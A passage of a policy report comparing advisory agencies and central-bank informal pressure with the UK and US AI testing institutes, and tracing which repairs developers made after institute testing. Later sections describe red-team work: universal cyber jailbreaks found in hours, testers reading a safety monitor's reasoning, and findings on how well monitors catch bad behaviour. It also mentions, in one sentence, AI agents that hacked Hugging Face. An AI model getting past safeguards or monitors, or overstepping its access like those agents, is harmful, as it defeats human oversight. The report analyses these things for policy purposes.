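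A better explanation is who values each board's work. Air crashes frighten people who fly, including members of Congress, whereas chemical accidents mostly harm plant workers and nearby residents. The CSB's supporters therefore have less political influence, which in Carpenter's theory leaves an agency more exposed. The NTSB also deals regularly with one federal department, which has staff whose job is to respond to it, while the CSB sends much of its advice to individual companies that it may never deal with again. The CSB has also criticised the Trump administration's plan to relax chemical safety rules, which is unlikely to have helped its budget.

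### Companies that volunteered for review

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) had less formal authority over companies than either board. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, set it up in October 1974 to advise on experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Scientists had raised the possible dangers themselves. At a February 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, they agreed to a voluntary moratorium on certain experiments. The committee turned the conference's conclusions into guidelines, which NIH issued in June 1976.

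The first version of the guidelines bound only research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Other federal agencies then agreed to require the same of the scientists they funded. Some officials had argued for formal regulations, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014), but the rules remained guidelines. NIH could threaten a university's grants, which gave it something close to a remedy power, but it had no such power over companies that paid for their own research.

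Many companies nevertheless submitted their work for NIH's approval, probably in part because they feared legislation. Members of Congress proposed extending the guidelines to industry, and some states and cities made their own rules, so a company that already complied could argue that a national law was unnecessary. But the threat of a national law is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the main bills had failed by the end of 1978, and NIH added a voluntary scheme for companies, with some protection for trade secrets, in 1980.

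With approval, a company that wanted to grow genetically engineered bacteria could also show its neighbours, investors and perhaps a court that a committee of scientists and laypeople had examined the plan. Companies gave up little by complying, because NIH revised the guidelines about every three months after 1978, so they were not stuck with outdated rules. They may have cooperated out of concern for their reputation, self-interest or both, and the surviving evidence does not show which.

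It also does not establish how many companies stayed away. Third World Network (2020), an advocacy group, pointed out that companies without public money could set their own safety rules unless they handled certain dangerous pathogens. The companies with the most to hide had the least reason to volunteer, and any AI institute that relies on voluntary testing has the same problem.

The committee lost its role to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had legal powers. By the 1990s much of the committee's work concerned gene therapy, which the FDA could regulate regardless of who had paid for the research. The FDA set out its authority in 1993, and in 1995 NIH and the FDA outlined an agreement for the FDA to take over the review of research protocols. NIH's director proposed ending the committee in 1996. After receiving 71 written comments from scientists, companies, patients' groups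 and others, NIH kept the committee for public discussion of new techniques but gave up approving individual protocols. NIH ended the committee's remaining reviews in 2019.

Voluntary review worked best before any regulator had clearly taken charge. Once companies had to satisfy the FDA, a second review mostly delayed them. Third World Network regretted the loss of the second review because it left more decisions to local biosafety committees, which companies without federal research money were not required to have.

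### A regulator that could ground an aircraft

The FAA must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it commercially in the US, and it can ground the aircraft afterwards. The power to refuse permission in advance goes further than anything in the EU AI Act. The FAA certified the first 737 MAX model on 8 March 2017. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

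The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) presents the findings of an 18-month investigation. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it, so it is a partisan document in form, but it drew on a large body of Boeing and FAA records. It blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by Boeing's managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

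The Boeing 737 MAX had new flight control software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. In the 2018 and 2019 crashes, that sensor gave false readings and the pilots could not recover. Boeing assumed in its safety case that pilots would react within about four seconds. It did not tell the FAA that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic.

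The FAA was entitled to ask for test data, but it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees who acted as its representatives, and it did not know enough about the software to ask the right questions. In the terms of the theory of real authority, the FAA had formal authority over the decision, but Boeing had most of the real authority. In one respect, the FAA's position was worse than that of a regulator with no right to information, because its certificate implied to airlines and passengers that somebody independent had checked.

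Boeing's financial interest in avoiding the crashes did not prevent them. *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) put the manufacturer's losses in the billions of dollars. A company that weighed those losses correctly would have fixed the software early. But Boeing was also under pressure to compete with Airbus and avoid the cost of extra pilot training, and both concerns were more immediate than an accident that might never happen.

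Better information would not have been enough either. After the first 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA had this warning and the power to ground the aircraft, but it sent pilots new instructions and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

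The scandal did not fully end the FAA's dependence on Boeing. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The NTSB found that four bolts were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft, and it listed the FAA's ineffective surveillance of Boeing among the contributing causes. The NTSB was able to reconstruct in detail what the FAA had missed in the factory, but only after the accident, when there was an aircraft to take apart and a specific failure to explain.

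This difference in timing limits what AI institutes can learn from the NTSB. AISI and CAISI mainly test models before release, when nobody knows which failure to look for. The NTSB's work is closest to investigating AI incidents that have already happened. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, neither institute had a legal right to the logs, whereas the NTSB can demand the equivalent after a plane crash. Some proposals would give AI institutes that right without the power to stop a release. The NTSB's record suggests this could lead to many small repairs and a public account of what went wrong. It gives much less reason to expect expensive changes, which in the case of ADS-B In took 67 deaths and the prospect of an act of Congress.

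### Whether people remember only the successes

The NTSB is a popular example of influence without legal powers, but popular examples can overstate how often such agencies succeed, because less is written about agencies that nobody listened to. Suppose that 20 agencies could investigate but not give orders, and that five of them became influential. If historians wrote about four of those five and only one of the other 15, readers would see an 80% success rate when the true rate was 25%.

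The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is a useful test case because it had many of the qualities that supposedly make advice influential. Congress created it in 1972 to give its members technical analysis. According to Kunkle's *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (1995), a main motive was to get advice from outside the executive branch. Its governing board had six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties. The office employed about 200 people and, by the Foundation for American Innovation's count, produced nearly 750 assessments and other papers.

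*Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary, 1995) described the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) as widely praised for impartial advice. Congress still eliminated its funding that year. Republicans had won control of Congress after promising to cut congressional staff, and the OTA's $22 million budget was an easy target. COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) records that an amendment to save the office failed in the Senate by 54 votes to 45. The office had some Republican defenders, including Representative Amo Houghton, who paid tribute to its staff in the Congressional Record the day before it closed.

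The closure of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) suggests that a good reputation does not reliably protect an agency. The OTA's reputation was strongest among people who read its reports, and few voters had heard of it. Kunkle traces the concern that it duplicated other agencies' work back to its creation. The White House later used the same argument against the Chemical Safety Board (CSB).

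The closure is weaker evidence that the OTA lacked influence. The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?* said that OTA reports only "occasionally" had a clear, identifiable impact. But the reports generally set out options instead of recommending one, and nobody had to reply to them, so a report could have changed how members of Congress understood a bill without anyone recording it. The NTSB makes specific requests, keeps the answers and publishes a score, so part of its apparent advantage may be that its influence is better recorded.

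The OTA is not a typical forgotten agency either, because people remember it for being closed by Congress. Bodies that published for years while nobody acted on their work would correct the sample best, but they are the hardest to find. Congress later wanted some of the OTA's capability back, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) describes its efforts since 2002 to build something similar inside the Government Accountability Office, its audit agency. Congress never repealed the law that created the OTA, so the office still has a mandate, but it has had no money or staff since 1995.

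## Historical cases of influence through convening and informal pressure

The NTSB publishes its requests and the replies, whereas central banks have often told firms privately what they would like them to do, without issuing an order. Some of these private requests later became public because a crisis led to an inquiry or a congressional hearing.

### The Bank of England's supervision by request

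The *Bank of England Act 1946* nationalised the Bank and, in section 4, let it request information from bankers and make recommendations to them. If the Treasury agreed, the Bank could also issue directions to make them comply. It has never issued one, according to Hewitt (2026), in *A balancing act in public ownership*, an article on the Bank's staff blog. The power covered only firms that the Treasury had formally declared to be bankers, and a Bank of England paper of April 1978 noted that the Treasury had never declared any, so the Bank could not have issued a direction at short notice.

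The governor, Lord Catto, had wanted a mild law. An early version of the bill would have let the Bank regulate the mix of assets that other banks held. Catto told the chancellor that this was "very dangerous at this stage", and the Treasury dropped the provision.

The Bank of England supervised banks through conversation. Blunden, the official in charge of supervision, acknowledged in *The supervision of the UK banking system* (1975) that no specific law gave the Bank this role. Until 1967, the head of the Bank's Discount Office did the work with a few deputies and about ten support staff. They discussed each bank's annual accounts with its managers, and bankers came in to talk about their plans as frankly, Blunden said, as they would to a priest or a marriage counsellor. The Independent describes how the Bank signalled approval with "a nod and a wink" and disapproval with the governor's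 raised eyebrows.

Banks had good reasons to heed the Bank of England's informal signals. The Bank lent to the discount houses, which dealt in short-term debt, when they ran short of cash. It also bought debt guaranteed by a select group of merchant banks at its best rate. In return, these firms let the Bank watch their business closely. Other banks could earn a series of recognitions, such as an account at the Bank, and accepted more supervision as they earned more of them.

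The group was also small, and its members knew one another. The Bank kept the same officials in the job for years so that they could get to know the managers. It asked other banks about a newcomer before recognising it. A banker who ignored a request therefore risked his standing with the governor and with the firms he borrowed from.

It is less clear how much the unused power to issue directions mattered. Hewitt suggests that having this power as a last resort may have helped the Bank stay independent of the government. Blunden thought the power suitable only for special situations. In *Supervision and central banking*, a 1987 speech he gave later as the Bank's deputy governor, he rejected the idea that its informal authority came only from its legal powers. He was defending his own institution, but access to credit does seem a more immediate reason to comply than an unused power.

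Supervision was weaker for banks further from the centre of the group. Blunden recalled in 1987 that before 1974 the Bank of England had concentrated almost entirely on the discount houses and the select merchant banks, leaving the rest "virtually unsupervised". The Bank's *Supervision of banks and other deposit-taking institutions*, written in 1978, gives a more favourable account and describes yearly reviews of other British banks too. Neither account establishes how often banks changed their plans because the Bank of England had asked them to.

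### The firms outside the club

In the late 1960s the Bank of England enforced strict limits on how much each bank could lend. Firms that did not count as banks escaped the limits and took some of the business. Many of these "fringe" firms held a certificate from the Board of Trade, a government department, stating that they carried on a banking business. The certificate only exempted them from the laws on moneylenders, and the department did not check the quality of their lending. But it looked like official approval, which helped the firms attract deposits.

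The Bank of England considered extending its informal control to more firms. The larger finance houses, which mostly lent to consumers, had accepted credit limits voluntarily from 1965, but several other firms resisted. There were serious doubts about whether the Bank could or should use the Bank of England Act 1946 against them. The Bank also thought it would be misleading to give such firms the status of banks, and it had given them no privileges that it could withdraw.

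In 1971 the Bank of England removed the lending limits, partly because it hoped the fringe banking sector would shrink once ordinary banks could compete with it. Instead, fringe firms borrowed heavily for short periods and lent the money to property developers. In November 1973 one of them, London and County Securities, could not renew its deposits, and large depositors began to withdraw from similar firms.

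The Bank quickly persuaded the clearing banks, the large banks that handled most everyday payments, to join a rescue known as the "lifeboat". Its committee first met on 28 December. The lifeboat eventually supported 26 companies, eight of which still went into receivership or liquidation. The Bank took 10% of the shared risk and the clearing banks took the rest.

The clearing banks helped partly because a wider panic could have damaged their own standing abroad. By August 1974 the support promised was approaching £1,200 million, or about 40% of their capital and reserves, and they refused to go further. The Bank carried the extra risk alone, and total support peaked at £1,285.4 million in March 1975.

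The crisis made fringe firms much more willing to accept supervision, because they hoped it would reassure depositors. In the summer of 1974, the Bank brought about 100 banks and 60 other deposit-takers into a voluntary scheme. Most had to send in detailed figures every quarter and discuss them with officials. The supervisory staff grew from about 15 to about 70 by 1978. Blunden thought the Bank might have prevented some of the trouble if it had had these figures a year or two earlier and been wise enough to understand them.

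He doubted that the voluntary scheme would have lasted on its own. Firms might have lost interest once the crisis had passed, he thought, and the largest banks, which were exempt at first, might never have joined. But the government soon promised legislation, and that promise sustained the scheme for almost four years. The Banking Act became law on 4 April 1979. In an answer recorded in Hansard's *Secondary banking safeguards*, the Treasury minister Nigel Lawson said it gave the Bank's supervision a statutory basis and extended it to nearly all deposit-takers. The Act was a response both to the crisis and to a 1977 European directive that required Britain to license such firms.

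After 1979 the Bank still tried private discussion first and saved its legal powers for serious cases. By 1987 Blunden worried that this approach would become harder. Many foreign banks had come to London and did not know the custom, and competition was encouraging British banks to think more about their rights than their duties.

### The rescue of Long-Term Capital Management

The Bank of England had spent decades building its relationships with banks, but in September 1998 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the US central bank, had a few days to deal with a firm it did not regulate. Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment partnership for wealthy investors. It bet that gaps between the prices of similar securities would narrow, and by the end of 1997 had about $30 of debt for every $1 of capital. After Russia stopped paying its debts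 in August 1998, the gaps widened. By the end of that month, LTCM had lost 52% of its value since the start of the year.

The New York Fed's president told Congress that Fed and Treasury officials visited the fund on 20 September and learned that its positions were much larger than market participants had thought (McDonough, 1998). He said the Fed feared that if the fund defaulted, its more than 75 trading partners would all try to sell at once, which could disrupt markets for days and make it more expensive for American businesses to borrow.

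Two days later, the Fed invited Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and J.P. Morgan to a meeting, and the Swiss bank UBS soon joined. They devised a joint rescue and presented it to a group of 13 firms that evening. On 23 September, 14 banks and securities firms agreed to take part, and two declined. The participants invested $3.625 billion for 90% of the fund, according to Fleming and Liu in *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management*. They had recovered all their money by the end of 1999.

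When creditors refinanced the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998, the Fed gave them a place to meet, shared its assessment of the danger and made many phone calls. It offered no money or guarantees, and its officials stayed out of the negotiations over terms. Greenspan (1998), then the Fed's chairman, called this providing "good offices" in *Private-sector refinancing of the large hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management*. He argued that the creditors joined because an orderly sale would protect more of their money.

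Even if the rescue was in their interest, the firms needed the Fed because each had a reason to hold back and let the others pay. The average contribution was about $259 million. Suppose a collapse would have cost each of the 14 firms $400 million. Each would have gained by paying its share if the rescue depended on it, but would have gained more if the other 13 had paid instead. A meeting makes it harder to hold back, because everyone can see who is refusing and make their own offer depend on the others'. The Fed was also a more neutral host than any of the firms, which competed with one another.

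McDonough denied that any Fed official had pressured anyone. Representative Jim Leach, who chaired the hearing, was less sure, and in the House Banking Committee's *Hedge Fund Operations* (1998) he described the firms as "summoned" to the Fed and into McDonough's "formidable presence". Nine of the 14 were large commercial banks, which the Fed supervises, so some may have found the invitation hard to refuse. But *A Hedge Fund Falters, So the Fed Persuades Big Banks to Ante Up* (Raghavan and Pacelle, 1998) reported that Merrill Lynch's chairman had also urged the others to put their misgivings aside, and the two refusals are evidence that firms could decline.

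LTCM itself did not take the Fed's advice. On the morning of the agreement, a group led by Warren Buffett offered to buy out the fund's partners for $250 million and then invest $3.75 billion in the fund. McDonough suspended the meeting and told LTCM's head that this was probably his best option. The fund did not accept before the offer expired at 12:30 p.m., reportedly because of legal problems.

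### What critics said about the rescue

Leach suspected that the Fed had helped LTCM's managers get a better deal than the market would have given them. At the price the 14 firms paid, the original owners' remaining 10% was worth about $400 million, compared with Buffett's offer of $250 million. In *Too Big to Fail?*, Dowd went further and argued that the Fed's intervention was unnecessary because the fund would not have failed anyway. Leach also raised a concern about competition, because 14 large firms that jointly controlled the fund could move markets more than they could as rivals.

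A more lasting concern was that banks would take bigger risks if they expected the Fed to arrange a rescue next time. Greenspan conceded that this could happen even though no public money was involved. *The Costs and Benefits of Moral Suasion* (Furfine, 2002) looked for signs of it in overnight loans between banks. These loans have no collateral, so a bank that others expect to fail will struggle to get one.

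The nine commercial banks in the rescue borrowed less and lent more at the height of the crisis, so they had evidently chosen to borrow less, and other banks were still willing to lend to them. Furfine concluded that the market did not expect LTCM's troubles to bankrupt them. However, large banks outside the rescue paid lower interest rates afterwards than before the crisis, which is consistent with lenders believing that the Fed had become more likely to protect any large bank.

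These results weaken the case for the rescue but do not settle it. As Furfine acknowledged, lenders may have stayed calm because they expected the government to save the nine banks. The Fed also worried that whole markets might seize up, which could happen without any large bank failing.

### The Basel Committee

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision was a response to the same turmoil as Britain's Banking Act. After several banks failed in 1974, the Bank of England led the effort to set up the committee, which brought together supervisors from the main industrial countries. It now writes international standards for banks, including how much capital they need to absorb losses.

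The Basel Committee's *Charter* states that its decisions "do not have legal force". The members, central banks and bank supervisors, decide by consensus. They commit to putting the Committee's standards into their own countries' rules by an agreed date and to letting other members review the result.

Most member jurisdictions implement the Basel Committee's standards, though often late. The final parts of Basel III, the reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis, were due on 1 January 2023. By the end of September 2025, the Committee counted the new rules on credit risk (borrowers not repaying) as in force in around 80% of its 27 member jurisdictions, and those on market risk (trading losses) in nearly 40%. In March 2026, the Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026) reported that about 75% of members had implemented the outstanding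 reforms or would do so shortly.

Countries outside the committee have made no such commitment, yet many use its standards. The Global Solutions Initiative cites a 2015 survey of 100 non-member jurisdictions. Of these, 90 were implementing or preparing to implement parts of the Basel II standards, and 81 were doing the same for their successor, Basel III. These figures include plans and partial use, so they overstate full adoption.

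Members of the Basel Committee face pressure from one another. The committee publishes a colour-coded table showing which standards each member has adopted, and grades how closely each member's rules match them. Britain's rules on stable funding and large exposures were graded "largely compliant", one grade below the top, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025). An official whose country gets a poor grade has to face the same colleagues at meetings usually held three times a year. The grade may also help that official persuade a reluctant finance minister to comply.

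Non-members get no grades, so the pressure on them probably comes mostly from markets. A bank from a country with unfamiliar rules may have to pay more to borrow abroad, and foreign supervisors may be slower to let it open a branch. Adopting a standard that investors already know is an easy way to reassure them, but it may not be the best choice for the country, because the committee designed its standards with large international banks in mind.

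The United States most clearly shows the limits of this pressure. *Basel Committee names and shames regulatory laggards* reported years ago that the committee had listed it with China and Mexico as late on important rules. American regulators first proposed rules to implement the final parts of Basel III in July 2023, then started again in March 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, the Fed was still preparing to finalise them on 1 December 2026, almost four years after the deadline. The United States has less reason to worry about what foreign investors think because its financial markets are so large.

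International standards can also help those who want weaker rules. Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* describes the 2023 American proposal as stricter than the Basel standards in places, and the 2026 version as closer to them. The Basel Committee intended its standards as a minimum, but banks can use them to argue that their government should require no more.

### When informal pressure works

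| | Number involved | Regular dealings | What the convener could withhold | Legal alternative | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks closest to the Bank of England, before 1974 | Small group | Yes, over many years | Credit and recognition | Unused power to issue directions | Accepted supervision |
| Fringe firms, before the crisis | Many | Few | Almost nothing | Doubtful use of the same power | Several resisted |
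| LTCM's creditors, 1998 | 16 | Yes, for the banks | Perhaps a supervisor's goodwill | None over the fund | 14 paid and two declined |
| Basel Committee members | 27 jurisdictions | About three meetings a year | A good grade | None | Wide adoption, often late |

Informal pressure worked best when there were few firms, they dealt with the agency regularly, it could withhold something they valued and the law offered a believable alternative. These conditions often occur together, so four examples cannot establish how much each one matters. The fringe firms are the best clue because their behaviour changed so quickly. In 1974 there were still many of them and the Bank had no new legal powers, but they suddenly needed the confidence that its supervision could give them. This suggests that an agency with something to withhold can succeed without the other conditions, at least during a crisis.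 If Blunden was right, the promise of a law then kept the firms cooperating.

The cost of cooperating also matters. The clearing banks met all four conditions but still stopped when the lifeboat threatened their own finances, as Aghion and Tirole's model would predict.

### How frontier AI developers compare

Informal pressure is easier to apply to a small group of firms, and CAISI has testing agreements with only five developers. But other developers, such as China's Z.ai, are outside the group. If testing made the five much slower to release models, some customers might move to developers that nobody tests, much as borrowers turned to fringe lenders when the Bank of England limited lending by ordinary banks.

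Developers release new models often, so they also deal with the institutes regularly. AISI's daily contact with companies resembles the way the old Discount Office worked. CAISI changed directors rapidly in 2026, which probably made such relationships harder to build.

The institutes' greatest weakness is that they have little to withhold from developers. A discount house needed the Bank's credit to survive a bad week, but developers can release a model without AISI's help, and they control access to it. CAISI may have somewhat more to offer through its role in federal purchasing. If a good evaluation became important for winning government contracts, developers would have a reason to cooperate even when they disliked the tests.

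An institute can also offer a kind of recognition when a developer names it in a system card. As with the fringe banks' certificates, customers might take AISI's name as a sign that a model is safe, although AISI does not certify safety. The developer would then get much of the benefit of approval without meeting any standard.

The legal alternative to voluntary cooperation, or "shadow of hierarchy", is the AI Act in the EU and export controls in the US. AISI depends on ministers to make the threat of a law believable. The Bank's experience suggests that a firm promise of legislation can support a voluntary scheme for years before Parliament passes a law.

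Getting AI developers to agree to something expensive, such as a joint delay, would probably be harder than arranging the LTCM rescue. The creditors stood to lose their own money within days, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the companies, at an uncertain time. Rivals that agreed to delay their products could also face the competition concerns that Leach raised.

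The Basel model would also be difficult to copy because its members can turn an agreed standard into rules that banks must follow, while AISI and CAISI cannot impose rules on AI developers. If the international network of AI institutes graded its members in the same way, a poor grade might embarrass a government, but a developer could still ignore the standard unless that government made it law.

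## What developers and governments changed after the institutes' work

The influence of AISI and CAISI is somewhat better documented than the Bank of England's influence on British banks, since nobody counted how often banks changed their plans at its request. Developers credit outside testers in their system cards, and ministers quote AISI in public. But this proves only that they noticed the work, not that they changed anything because of it.

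Evidence that an institute caused a change is strong if the institute made a specific finding first, the company or minister credits that finding, and nothing else easily explains the change. It is moderate if something else could have produced much the same result, and weak if it shows little more than that the change came after the institute's work.

### How many models the institutes have tested

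AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2025). The science department gave the same figure in its annual report in July 2026 (DSIT, 2026). That report covers the year to March 2026, and AISI has tested several major models since then, so the total is presumably higher now.

CAISI's May 2026 figure of more than 40 is a count of evaluations, including some on models that NIST said were still unreleased. If CAISI tests a model before and after its release, that may count as two evaluations, so the figures don't show which institute has tested more models.

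In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had let AISI test their newest models before release. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on testing. Outsiders therefore learn about many tests only from the developers.

AISI had worse access to models in its early days. In spring 2024 it was still trying to get unreleased models from several developers, and techUK's *Fourth Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* describes a round of tests that April on models already available to the public. A developer can still fix a flaw found at that stage, but people have already been using the flawed model. By July 2026 AISI had access agreements with the major developers, though it lost access to new models for 17 days that autumn.

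### Flaws found and repaired

The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* says its testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined. In a March answer recorded in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister said that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic had dealt with "a large number" of them before release. Another answer that spring, also published by UK Parliament, credited AISI with "tangible changes" to models. Neither answer identifies a specific vulnerability or gives a number.

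Other sources give numbers, but they vary enormously. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) refers to dozens of vulnerabilities. In June 2026 a minister told the UK Parliament that AISI had identified tens of thousands, but that figure came from a single study of attacks on AI agents in fields such as finance, healthcare and customer service. The study probably counted each successful attack separately. A tester who finds one weakness and exploits it in 500 ways could report one vulnerability or 500, so these totals are a poor guide to influence.

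Developers' own accounts are better evidence, because a company that credits an outside tester with a fix also admits that its defences had a flaw. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information, and that their findings had informed changes to its defences.

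According to the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI gave AISI's testers the exact wording of its safety policies and let them read the reasoning of the automated monitor that checks the model's replies. Unlike a real attacker, the testers could also see immediately which messages the filters had flagged. Over several rounds of testing, AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI improved the system in response.

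AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing. Its testers often needed only hours to develop one. Some jailbreaks let the model work through long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks AISI reported.

This is strong evidence that AISI caused particular repairs. OpenAI had already spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time on automated searches for the same kind of flaw, universal jailbreaks, and four private testing organisations had been working on the problem since 3 June. AISI still found jailbreaks in every round. Someone else might have found the same flaws soon afterwards, but OpenAI credits AISI with the reports it acted on.

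The evidence that AISI made GPT-5.6 much safer overall is weaker. AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. If a filter has 200 weaknesses and testers fix ten, an attacker still has 190 to find. A good repair can fix many related weaknesses at once, but OpenAI does not say how many of its repairs did so.

OpenAI gives before-and-after figures for the best jailbreak from its own automated search. The attack succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks before further repairs and on none afterwards. There is no equivalent figure for AISI's jailbreaks. OpenAI also describes the two sets of repairs slightly differently. It says it fixed everything the private testers found before launch, but that it "has worked to" fix what AISI reported.

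AISI could not check OpenAI's repairs to an earlier model, GPT-5.5, because it was unable to run proper tests on the final version before release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had dealt with a problem in the model's safeguards, and that its other outside testers had confirmed this. A finding can therefore lead to a repair without anyone in government knowing whether it worked.

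Much of AISI's other work on GPT-5.6 measured what the model could do. The most capable version, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. AISI also found that monitors caught more bad behaviour when they could read the model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions. Both results would help a developer choose safeguards, but OpenAI does not describe any change that followed from them. It based its rating of the model's cyber risk largely on internal tests.

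### CAISI's missing credits

Transformer observed that the 2026 system cards mention AISI but not CAISI, which is fairly accurate for GPT-5.6. That model's card has separate sections on AISI's tests of cyber capabilities, sabotage, monitoring and safeguards, and the parts covering those subjects do not mention CAISI.

But only a few months earlier, in April 2026, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 listed separate sections on cyber evaluations by CAISI and AISI. CAISI's absence from the GPT-5.6 card is therefore probably not due to a lack of skill. CAISI may have tested GPT-5.6 and reported only to officials. In June, the administration stopped it from publishing model assessments, and the same caution could have kept its results out of OpenAI's card.

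Transformer reported the same imbalance in the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as two configurations of one model. Fable has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a few trusted partners. A flaw in Fable's safeguards is serious because anyone who gets past them may have something close to Mythos.

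For 2026, the public evidence that CAISI changed a developer's safeguards is weak, and consists mostly of its own general statement about product improvements.

### Releases that went ahead

There is no publicly documented case in which a finding by AISI or CAISI delayed or stopped a release. In 2026 developers repeatedly released models while AISI still had concerns or unfinished work. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 without AISI having checked its final safeguards, and released GPT-5.6 even though AISI expected to find more jailbreaks.

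Fable 5 is the most disputed case. Anthropic released it on 9 June, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5*. A week later, a member of the House of Lords said that AISI had found ways round the model's safeguards before the launch, including some that could have let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released it "regardless" (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The minister confirmed that AISI had tested the model but did not say whether Anthropic had fixed those flaws before the release, so it is unclear whether the peer's criticism is fair.

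AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra shortly before its release in September, according to a government spokesperson quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. OpenAI added restrictions for that model, including stricter isolation, but Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) attributes them to the model's capabilities, which had reached the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework. AISI's tests may have supported that judgement, but the only public evidence of a link is the order of events.

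This pattern fits Aghion and Tirole's model. The lack of recorded delays is not conclusive, because AISI may never have asked for one, and a developer might take three extra days to fix a jailbreak without mentioning it. A two-month delay against a company's wishes would be much harder to hide, so the absence of any such case is more informative.

AISI could not have relied on ministers to stop a launch either. In January 2026, an MP asked what the government could do to delay or prohibit a model's release if AISI judged that it might seriously help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Narayan pointed to laws that can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts and to existing protections against chemical and biological incidents, but named no power to keep the model off the market.

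The US government interfered with releases in 2026, but apparently not because of CAISI. Transformer, citing Politico, lists seven officials who took part in the first White House discussions about Mythos, none of whom worked at CAISI. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. CAISI may have helped officials understand a problem that others had already decided to act on.

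In this case, the government's decision may have led to more testing, rather than being a result of testing. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it promised to work more closely with the US government on pre-release testing and information sharing. That is moderate evidence that export controls can get a company to cooperate more, but not of CAISI's own influence.

### The Mythos evaluation and the letter to businesses

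AISI's influence on British policy is easier to trace. In April 2026, AISI evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model that Anthropic had just announced, and found the model substantially better at cyberattacks than any it had tested before. It also estimated that frontier models' capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before. On 15 April, about a week after the announcement, two ministers included both findings in an open letter to business leaders (Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*).

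Shortening the doubling time from eight months to four raises annual growth from about 2.8-fold to eightfold. The ministers' letter may have made the finding sound broader than it was, because it referred to "frontier model capabilities" in general. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave the eight-month figure for the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate, and the newer estimate probably used a similar measure.

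Kendall and Jarvis asked companies to discuss cyber risk at board level and to obtain Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic security. They also recommended a free service from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that warns organisations of possible attacks.

AISI clearly supplied much of the letter's content, but the evidence that it prompted the letter is only moderate. Anthropic had itself announced the model, and the ministers also mentioned that OpenAI had, the night before, expanded its programme that gives security professionals access to its cyber tools. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) noted that the head of the NCSC published his own warning in the Financial Times at about the same time. Ministers might well have written to businesses without AISI, but they would have had to rely more on Anthropic's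 description of its own product, which sceptical executives could have dismissed as marketing.

AISI's findings seem to have changed the urgency of the advice more than its content. The ministers acknowledged that the steps they recommended were the same ones that protect against traditional cyberattacks. The letter is also not evidence that any business acted on the advice. A researcher could look for an effect by comparing applications for Cyber Essentials before and after 15 April, although news of Mythos would have encouraged some companies to apply anyway.

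By June AISI and the NCSC had also published joint guidance on preparing cyber defences for frontier AI. A minister told the Lords that the government had worked with the NCSC to advise companies and regulators because of the risks from Mythos in particular. The guidance is somewhat better evidence of AISI's influence, because AISI helped produce it. The NCSC would probably have published something similar on its own, but perhaps later and with less knowledge of the models.

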